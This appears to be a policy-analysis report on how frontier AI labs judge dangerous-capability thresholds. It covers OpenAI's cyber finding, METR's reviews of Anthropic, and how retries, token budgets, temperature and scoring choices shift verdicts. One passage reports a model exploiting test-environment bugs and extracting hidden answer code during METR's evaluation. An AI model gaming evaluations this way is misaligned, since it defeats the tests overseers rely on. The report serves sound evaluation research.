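OpenAI also loosened the wording when it announced the finding. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, telling reporters that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The company's announcement used nearly the same words. This wording omits "of all severity levels" and "critical", and "without a person guiding each step" seems easier to satisfy than "without human intervention".

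The definition's other condition, on new kinds of attack, might have fitted the evidence better, because it doesn't require "many" systems. The browser attack arguably meets it, although breaking into one program is much less than a complete attack on a bank or a power company. OpenAI has not stated which condition it relied on.

The finding still seems reasonable. A model that can break into the current release of a widely used browser in under two days, with almost no help, has much of the ability that the definition describes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had said that the Critical level "sounds extremely high". But a sceptic could have used the same documents to reach the opposite verdict, arguing that two expert-tested targets are not "many" and that Irregular saw fully hardened systems resist attack.

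OpenAI declared a crossing that its definition did not clearly require and accepted weeks of delay, whereas critics of judgement expect company leaders to explain away unwelcome results. This is only modest evidence in favour of its process, because OpenAI released Astra two days after the finding. A verdict that would have kept the model off the market for a year would have been a harder test.

### An outside check on Anthropic's reasoning

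A judgement that a threshold was not crossed is harder to check, because nothing dramatic follows from it. In May 2026, METR reviewed one such judgement, from Anthropic's February risk report. The report had argued, partly from a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, that neither that model nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very small risk of catastrophe by automating research.

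METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In addition, Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

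If nine of ten people surveyed answer "no" and the tenth leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a "no" makes the result look unanimous. EPA's rules for missing ozone readings guard against an equivalent practice. Anthropic's mistake may not have been deliberate, but it made the model look safer, and no written rule for missing answers prevented it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. Both kinds of evidence arrived after Anthropic had released the model, and the absence of public reports could not have been evidence any earlier. METR therefore accepts Anthropic's conclusion but considers the evidence Anthropic used inadequate. Anthropic could have reached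 the same conclusion by luck, so the agreement tells us little about whether its process will work for the next model.

The review does support one part of the case for judgement. METR could find the errors because Anthropic had put its argument in writing and shared additional non-public material. If Anthropic had only announced that the model was below the threshold, reviewers would have had no argument to correct. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to the review.

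### The rule inside a judgement

Anyone who turns several results into one verdict uses an aggregation rule, even if they never write it down. The rule covers how many tests must agree, whether one striking success outweighs many failures, and what to do with missing results. A numerical trigger makes these choices visible, whereas outsiders have to guess them from the verdicts when evaluators rely on judgement.

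OpenAI's biological tests of Astra show how much can depend on such choices. Four tests indicate whether a model has reached the High level, at which it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
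| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With the adjusted scores, Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests, up from two with the unadjusted scores, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. The adjustment moves Astra above the threshold on the test of hands-on knowledge, where its scores correspond to 38 right answers out of 60, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Excluding the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

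OpenAI thinks models may have saturated this test and the one on unpublished protocols, and is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one of the two remaining tests and below it on the other.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four different tests. Astra reached the threshold on none of them, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. OpenAI's two verdicts in biology, one with three of four tests at the threshold and one with none, are consistent with at least three rules. OpenAI might require one test to reach its threshold, or half of them, or a majority. If a future model reached the threshold on one Critical test, it would count as Critical under the first rule but not under the other two. An outsider cannot predict what OpenAI would decide in that case, and perhaps OpenAI's own panel could not either.

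The cybersecurity verdict appears to follow a different rule. OpenAI gave a few demonstrated successes more weight than many failures, including Astra's failures on 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges. It also gives no indicative threshold in its written account of the cyber tests, although it uses such thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement. The difference may be justified, because a working attack on a browser proves that the model can do it at least once, while a high score on a biology quiz is only indirect evidence that a novice could make a weapon.

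OpenAI could write those reasons down before the next model arrives without giving up judgement. It could state, for instance, that a working attack on the current release of any system on an agreed list is enough for a Critical finding in cybersecurity, and that biology needs two tests above their thresholds or one laboratory trial. The Safety Advisory Group could still recommend a different verdict if a test proved faulty, as the browser test did at first. The group would then have to explain why it was departing from a specific rule, and reviewers like METR could judge the explanation.

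## How far retries, budgets and sampling settings move the score

The more a setting moves the score, the more precisely a trigger rule needs to specify it. A policy can leave out the token budget if doubling it adds half a point, but if doubling it adds ten points, the choice of budget may decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Evaluators have now measured most of these effects, mainly on hacking and software tasks.

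### Retries

Testers estimate pass@k with a formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where c of n runs succeeded. A simpler method, which takes the observed success rate c/n as p and computes 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose a model's true chance of solving a task is 0.2, so its true pass@5 is 67%. If many testers each made ten runs and used the simpler method, their estimates would average only about 59%. A tester who saw no successes would estimate zero, which is 67 points too low, while one who saw four would estimate 92%, which is only 25 points too high.

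The formula avoids this because any five of the ten runs are five independent attempts, so the share of all such groups that contain a success is right on average. The tester needs at least k runs, and preferably many more, because with exactly five runs the estimate of pass@5 for a single task can only be 0 or 100%.

As the earlier hacking suite showed, the gain from retries depends on how a model's chances are spread over the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could raise its score from around 50% to about two thirds, while requiring every attempt to succeed would lower it to about one third. Retries could therefore lift the model past a cut-off of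 60%, but probably not one of 75%. The group of tasks it never solved may shrink with more runs, since a task that the model solves once in a hundred attempts would usually look impossible after six.

Results varied even more between attempts in a joint exercise by government testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two unnamed models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. For Model E, the number was 39.

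Model F's average success rate on Intercode was 56.5%. If the 45 tasks with mixed results succeeded half the time on average, its score over ten attempts would be about 28% when every attempt must succeed and about 85% when one success is enough. Almost any plausible policy cut-off lies between those two numbers. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k for cases where one success is enough.

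Retries also give a grader more chances to pass a failed attempt by mistake. If an automatic grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model that can't do a task at all has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success in 50 tries. A tester who reports pass@50 therefore needs a much more accurate grader than one who reports pass@1, or people to check each success.

### Success half the time or four times in five

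A policy can also ask how long a task the model can complete at a given level of reliability. METR's time horizon is the length of such a task, measured by how long a human expert would need for it. METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for a human, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

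horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so a model with a small β has an 80% horizon far below its 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data file to list both horizons for recent models, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
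| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

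The 50% horizon is between four and ten times the 80% horizon, so a policy that names a task length without a success rate leaves its threshold largely undefined. The choice of success rate can also reverse the order of two models. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its 80% horizon is shorter. Only Opus 4.6 would cross a threshold of eight hours at 50%, and only Gemini would cross one of 80 minutes at 80%. On these figures, the two models' horizons are equal at a success rate of roughly 73%. However, the intervals overlap so much that a larger set of tasks could change either result.

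According to a reply to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the 80% horizon began as an afterthought and is read off the same curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. It therefore depends heavily on the curve's shape. When METR fitted eleven other plausible curves to Opus 4.6's results, the model's 80% horizon varied by a factor of about two and its 50% horizon by about 1.5.

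In one of these checks, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is at least as good as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the fitted curve has to slope gently to account for those failures, which moves the point where it reaches 50% towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A danger threshold set at a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore classify the real model as dangerous but not the better hypothetical one.

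The choice of tasks matters about as much. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how few tasks there are.

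METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, including its own figure for Mythos Preview. For a policy concerned with long, unattended operations, a 99% horizon might be more relevant than either published horizon. METR does not publish one because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

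For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, the result depended mostly on how the testers scored cheating. METR (2026) caught the model exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

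METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A fixed rule based on the time horizon could not have produced a verdict without specifying how to treat cheating, and the three obvious ways of treating it give very different numbers.

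### Token budgets

Older models made poor use of larger budgets because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In the government exercise, for example, both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens, and raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely changed Model E's results.

Model E's transcripts also show why testers can't judge a budget just by how often the model runs out. Model E hit the 2.5-million-token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but it was mostly repeating itself, so the high rate isn't strong evidence that the limit was too low. Seah and colleagues found that in 55% of Model E's runs, one step of its written reasoning was nearly identical to the one before. Model F tended to give up long before the limit.

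More recent models use the extra tokens. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so going from 2 to 4 million tokens helps about as much as going from 20 to 40 million. To illustrate the risk this poses for thresholds, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. It would gain about 5.4 percentage points with each doubling and cross a 20% cut-off at about 14 million tokens, so a tester with a smaller budget would report that it was below the threshold.

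The best evidence on long attacks comes from AISI's 32-step network simulation, The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of the 10 attempts, and it finished 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still progressing when it reached the token limit, so AISI expects it would do better with more tokens.

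Whether Mythos Preview crosses a 50% cut-off depends on the measure. It completed 69% of the steps on average and its estimated pass@5 is 92%, both above the cut-off, but only 30% of its attempts succeeded. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so that version would cross the cut-off on the share of successful attempts too.

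Ten attempts, however, are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The same post gives 3 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, but AISI had earlier reported 2. The extra success raises the model's estimated pass@5 from 78% to 92%.

The effect of budgets varies by field and model. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with the clearest gains in cybersecurity and software. The models used more tokens on tasks that take human experts longer, and newer models gained more from a larger budget. A fixed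 low cap therefore understates the newest models' abilities most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising the caps changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

AISI still uses a low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates a model's time horizon, so that it can compare models over time. The horizon is the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Under that cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, always solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours with the cap, and solved the sixth every time without it. A low cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, so a tester who used AISI's capped figure to judge whether a model crosses one would underestimate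 the danger.

The budget matters less when a policy compares models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open models, which anyone can download, with closed models of similar ability, giving each model five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI repeated the test with 50 million tokens and more tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. A rule such as "no more capable than models already available" might be less sensitive to the budget than a rule with an absolute cut-off, if both models get the same budget and are of similar age.

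The price of a token also varies between models. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, at the developers' advertised prices. For the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If the attacker can retry freely, a test that gives both models the same number of tokens and attempts makes DeepSeek look safer than it is.

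Extra tokens and extra attempts are partly interchangeable, because an agent can abandon one approach and try another within a single long attempt. *Humans don't just sample* points out that pass@k is an awkward fit for such agents, since they normally stop once they have solved the task. A tester with 50 million tokens could spend them on one attempt or on five attempts of 10 million. AISI's models solved some tasks only beyond 10 million tokens, which suggests that short retries would miss some of what a long attempt can do.

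Testers can check whether the budget affects a model's score by plotting the score against the amount spent. METR (2026) suggests that if the curve is nearly flat, testers can report the raw score at a reasonable budget, but if extra spending brings large gains, the measure itself has to account for spending. A trigger rule could sensibly require the developer to raise the budget until another doubling adds less than, say, two points, and to report the whole curve if it never levels off.

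### Temperature and other sampling settings

Temperature affected scores less. Seah and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten attempts per task. Model E's success rate declined above 0.85. Model F did best at 0.55, but its success rate varied much less with temperature.

They attribute the difference partly to two other settings, top-p and top-k, which stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens (top-k), and only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 0.95 (top-p). Model E had neither restriction, so a high temperature could make it choose very unlikely tokens more often. A rule that fixes the temperature but not top-p and top-k therefore controls only part of the randomness.

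Temperature has a similarly small effect in safety tests. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent a model a set of risky prompts, each 100 times. The share of unsafe or otherwise failed responses rose from 5.5% at a temperature of zero to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. That rise would change the verdict if the cut-off were 7%, but most cut-offs would not be so close to the measured rates.

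Those averages don't show how temperature interacts with retries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested attempts to make a model comply with 100 malicious prompts. The success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success on individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose.

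Suppose that at a temperature of zero, a model always complies with 40 of 100 prompts and never with the other 60. Its compliance rate is 40% whether the tester makes one attempt per prompt or ten. At a higher temperature, it complies 85% of the time with the first 40 prompts and 10% of the time with the rest. The single-attempt rate (pass@1) is still 40%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts averages 79%. A tester who measured only pass@1 would conclude that temperature makes no difference, and would miss that the higher setting nearly doubles the average chance of success for an attacker who can try each prompt ten times.

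A developer therefore has to search for the best temperature for the statistic the policy uses, and that temperature will probably be higher for pass@10 than for pass@1.

### Prompts, tools and the number of runs

Prompt wording had a modest effect in the government exercise. On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5% with the standard prompt and about 62% to 63% with two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning. Model F's score fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one of these prompts and 50.8% with the other. Both prompts use common techniques for improving performance, so a developer that adopted one without checking might have lowered its model's score by about five points.

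Removing a tool also lowered scores somewhat. Without the tool for running Python programs, the models ran Python through the command line instead, which used 13 times as many tokens for Model E on Intercode and 120 times as many for Model F. Under a tight token limit, removing the tool could have lowered scores much more.

The number of runs affects the precision of the score more than its expected value. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task but barely changed between five and ten. On the earlier suite of 20 hacking tasks, going from five attempts to ten would cut the standard error only from 9.4 points to 9.2, so writing new tasks would help more.

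Five runs are too few when successes are rare, since a model that solves a task 2% of the time would usually fail all five and look incapable. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that varies the number of runs by task, stopping once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continuing longer for weak models, where rare successes matter most. In evaluations of 200 tasks with ten planned runs each, it avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs and led to equivalent overall conclusions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the method as a free tool. A trigger rule could use it, as long as the decision to stop depends on the precision of the estimate and not on which side of the cut-off it falls.

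### What evaluators disclose

Readers can only allow for these settings if testers publish them. The government institutes and METR now do so for many of their tests.

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks for comparing open and closed models | 5 | 2.5 million tokens | Average success rate |
| AISI, hardest hacking tasks | 5 | 50 million tokens | Average success rate at each level of difficulty |
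| AISI, The Last Ones, newest models | 10 | 100 million tokens | Average steps completed, and number of complete attacks |
| METR, time horizons | 6 | A token limit and a time limit | Task length at 50% and 80% success |
| Seah and colleagues, temperature test | 10 | 2.5 million tokens | Average success rate |

Token budgets differ by a factor of 40, even within one institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's hardest hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, so that score isn't directly comparable with one from a 2.5-million-token test.

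These columns still omit settings that can matter. For example, GPT-6 Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself in OpenAI's browser test, so neither "one attempt" nor a time in hours fully describes the effort. AISI wants evaluators to report token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits with every result, but notes that only some organisations do.

### Which settings can change a verdict

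Whether a setting changes the verdict depends on how far the score is from the cut-off. At a score of 5% or 95%, few reasonable choices would change it. In the middle of the range, a policy needs to specify the statistic, the reliability level, how to treat cheating and, for recent models, the token budget, because any of these can move a score by tens of points or change a time horizon several-fold. Prompt wording and temperature usually move a single-attempt score by only a few points, so a developer could leave them to the tester and add a safety margin of five or ten points. The exception is when the policy counts retries, because temperature can then matter much more.

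This ranking rests mainly on hacking and software tasks, which computers can grade cheaply and repeatedly. AISI calls it an open question whether its findings on budgets apply elsewhere, and cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue for all software tasks. Hardly anyone has measured how scores on biological-weapons tests change with the budget or the number of attempts, even though developers' policies attach some of their strictest safeguards to the biological-weapons threshold.

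A fairly cheap experiment would answer many of the remaining questions. Testers would run one recent model on a large suite at three temperatures, with at least ten attempts per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. If they recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, the same runs would also give the results for every smaller budget. They could then compute the verdict for each combination of budget, temperature, statistic and cut-off, and count how often each setting changed it.

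Running the experiment on all 96 tasks in AISI's full suite would take 2,880 attempts. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, that would cost about $29,000, well within METR's suggested limit of $2 million. The testers should also repeat part of the experiment with smaller token limits set in advance, because a model told it has only 2 million tokens may work differently from one stopped at 2 million without warning. The same design would work for written biology tasks, although paying experts to grade the answers would probably cost more than running the model.

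## How far the averaging period moves the verdict: Anthropic's research-speed threshold in 2026

Retries and token budgets change the score of a single model. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace at which successive models improve, so the verdict also depends on which months the company compares. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had not sped up enough to meet this threshold, but in November it announced that it had. Published estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

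### What the policy means by double speed

The threshold covers AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic currently assesses only the automation of AI research, which could also speed up the development of every other dangerous capability.

Anthropic gives two ways to meet it. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

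- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.
- The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
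- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

At double the baseline rate, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, and a company moving at double speed would achieve the same increase in one year.

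Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic kept the first meaning and ruled out the second.

The two meanings are far apart. If computing power still only triples each year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour that would take. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistants don't supply it. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour,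 so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps about ten once the easy ideas have run out. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of this threshold.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's finding that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, but it considered its models a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

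Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its review on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner and Brinsa both report that METR used the private report's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

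At 1.97 times the old pace, two years of baseline progress take twelve months and about five days. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, though METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. If the policy dropped extra decimal digits, as EPA does with ozone readings, 1.97 would become 1.9 and stay below the threshold. Ordinary rounding would make it 2.0. A rounding rule would give everyone the same answer, but the estimate is uncertain by much more than the 0.03 that separates it from 2.

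The next steps came in Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company planning to sell shares to the public describes its risks. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already noticed one only afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

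A day before that last filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two documents can both be right despite their different answers, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Tests of Mythos 5.2 can show whether it could replace Anthropic's research staff, which the card says it does not seem close to doing, but they reveal little about the pace of progress, which has to be measured across a series of models.

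The verdict went from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. A yearly rate can hardly change in that time, so the new verdict probably came from new forecasts or a new reading of the old evidence.

Letting expectations count makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old, and a company that waits for proof will add its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's public report.

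On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The threshold need not have prompted the pause, since version 3.1 of the policy made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the current version was still 3.4, in force since July, so the verdict had changed without a change in the definition.

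### Which earlier pace to compare with

METR published a broader document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

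Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main figure still public comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

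A ratio like this depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on some index in the first year, 8 in the second and 16 in the third.

| Baseline | Earlier pace (points a year) | Ratio | Verdict at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year before | 8 | 2.0 | Crossed |
| Average of both earlier years | 9 | 1.8 | Not crossed |
| The faster earlier year | 10 | 1.6 | Not crossed |

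Anthropic's policy specifies the fastest extended pace, so the last row applies if a year counts as extended. Using the fastest pace keeps a slow period from making an ordinary year look unusually fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

But choosing the fastest period also introduces a bias. Suppose the true pace was a steady 10 points a year, but measurement error moves each year's figure by about 1.5 points. The highest of three such figures will average about 11.3. If the true pace then doubles to 20, the ratio will come out at about 1.8 instead of 2, and the company will miss a true crossing. Taking the highest of several ozone monitor readings overstated pollution in the same way.

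The policy defines "extended" as at least three model generations, not a fixed length of time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an early version of Mythos Preview in April. If each counts as a generation, three fit into about five months, and the period would shrink further as the company sped up. The policy sets no minimum duration for the new, faster pace.

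It is also unclear whose progress counts, because the policy refers to progress in AI capabilities that "we've observed", which could mean progress in Anthropic's own models or in everyone's. When METR included models from all developers, its ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading.

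The blogger nostalgebraist makes the strongest case for a wider baseline in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. On the ordinary Epoch index, the industry's best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and almost all of that speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, at different times, so the frontier as a whole has not sped up fourfold. Anthropic's speedup may simply be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than OpenAI's.

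Suppose OpenAI sped up from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic from 9 to 18 in 2025. Anthropic's ratio would be 2.0 against its own history but only 1.1 against OpenAI's pace. Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time, so that pace could qualify as the fastest "in the absence of significant AI contributions".

This argument is stronger about the baseline than about the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up, but reasoning training is a change of method, so it would not show up in compute growth alone. Some of the evidence METR used to weigh such explanations is redacted.

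### When the faster pace began

METR divides the record at October 2025. Moving such a break changes both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Suppose the invented series gained its 8 points evenly over the middle year, then gained 6 points in the first half of the last year and 10 in the second.

| Where the break falls | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the second year | 9.3 | 13.3 | 1.4 |
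| End of the second year | 9.0 | 16.0 | 1.8 |
| Middle of the third year | 9.6 | 20.0 | 2.1 |

An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the sharpest contrast tends to exaggerate the change, much like a tester who tries ten scaffolds and reports only the best result.

There may be no break in the trend. Epoch AI has compared seven ways of describing progress over time. Three use straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line that can break once if the data justify it. The other four are curves that bend upwards at different rates, including a quadratic and an exponential.

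When progress follows a curve, the ratio between two years' speeds depends on which years the analyst compares. If an index follows the quadratic 8t + 2t², where t is time in years, it gains 10, 14, 18 and 22 points in its first four years. The fourth year is 2.2 times as fast as the first, but only 1.6 times as fast as the second and 1.2 times as fast as the third. Under Anthropic's policy, the verdict would depend on which year was the last in which AI contributed little to research. The company has crossed the threshold if that was the first year, but not if it was the second.

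A longer averaging period smooths out more noise but takes longer to show a change in pace. If the pace doubles on 1 January, a trend fitted to the latest twelve months will show only about 1.5 times the old pace at the end of June. The table assumes a new model every two months, a typical error of 2 points in each model's score, a true pace that rises from 15 to 30 points a year, and a tester who knows the old pace exactly.

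| Window | Wait until it contains only the faster pace | 95% range for the measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 24 months | 24 months | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The EPA can average ozone over three years because a city's air changes slowly. An AI company that waited two years for a precise ratio would have trained several generations of models by then.

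### Unreleased models and one-off jumps

METR had scores for Anthropic's released models and also for internal models that outsiders normally don't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a Haiku card, and 1.9 once the additional internal models were included.

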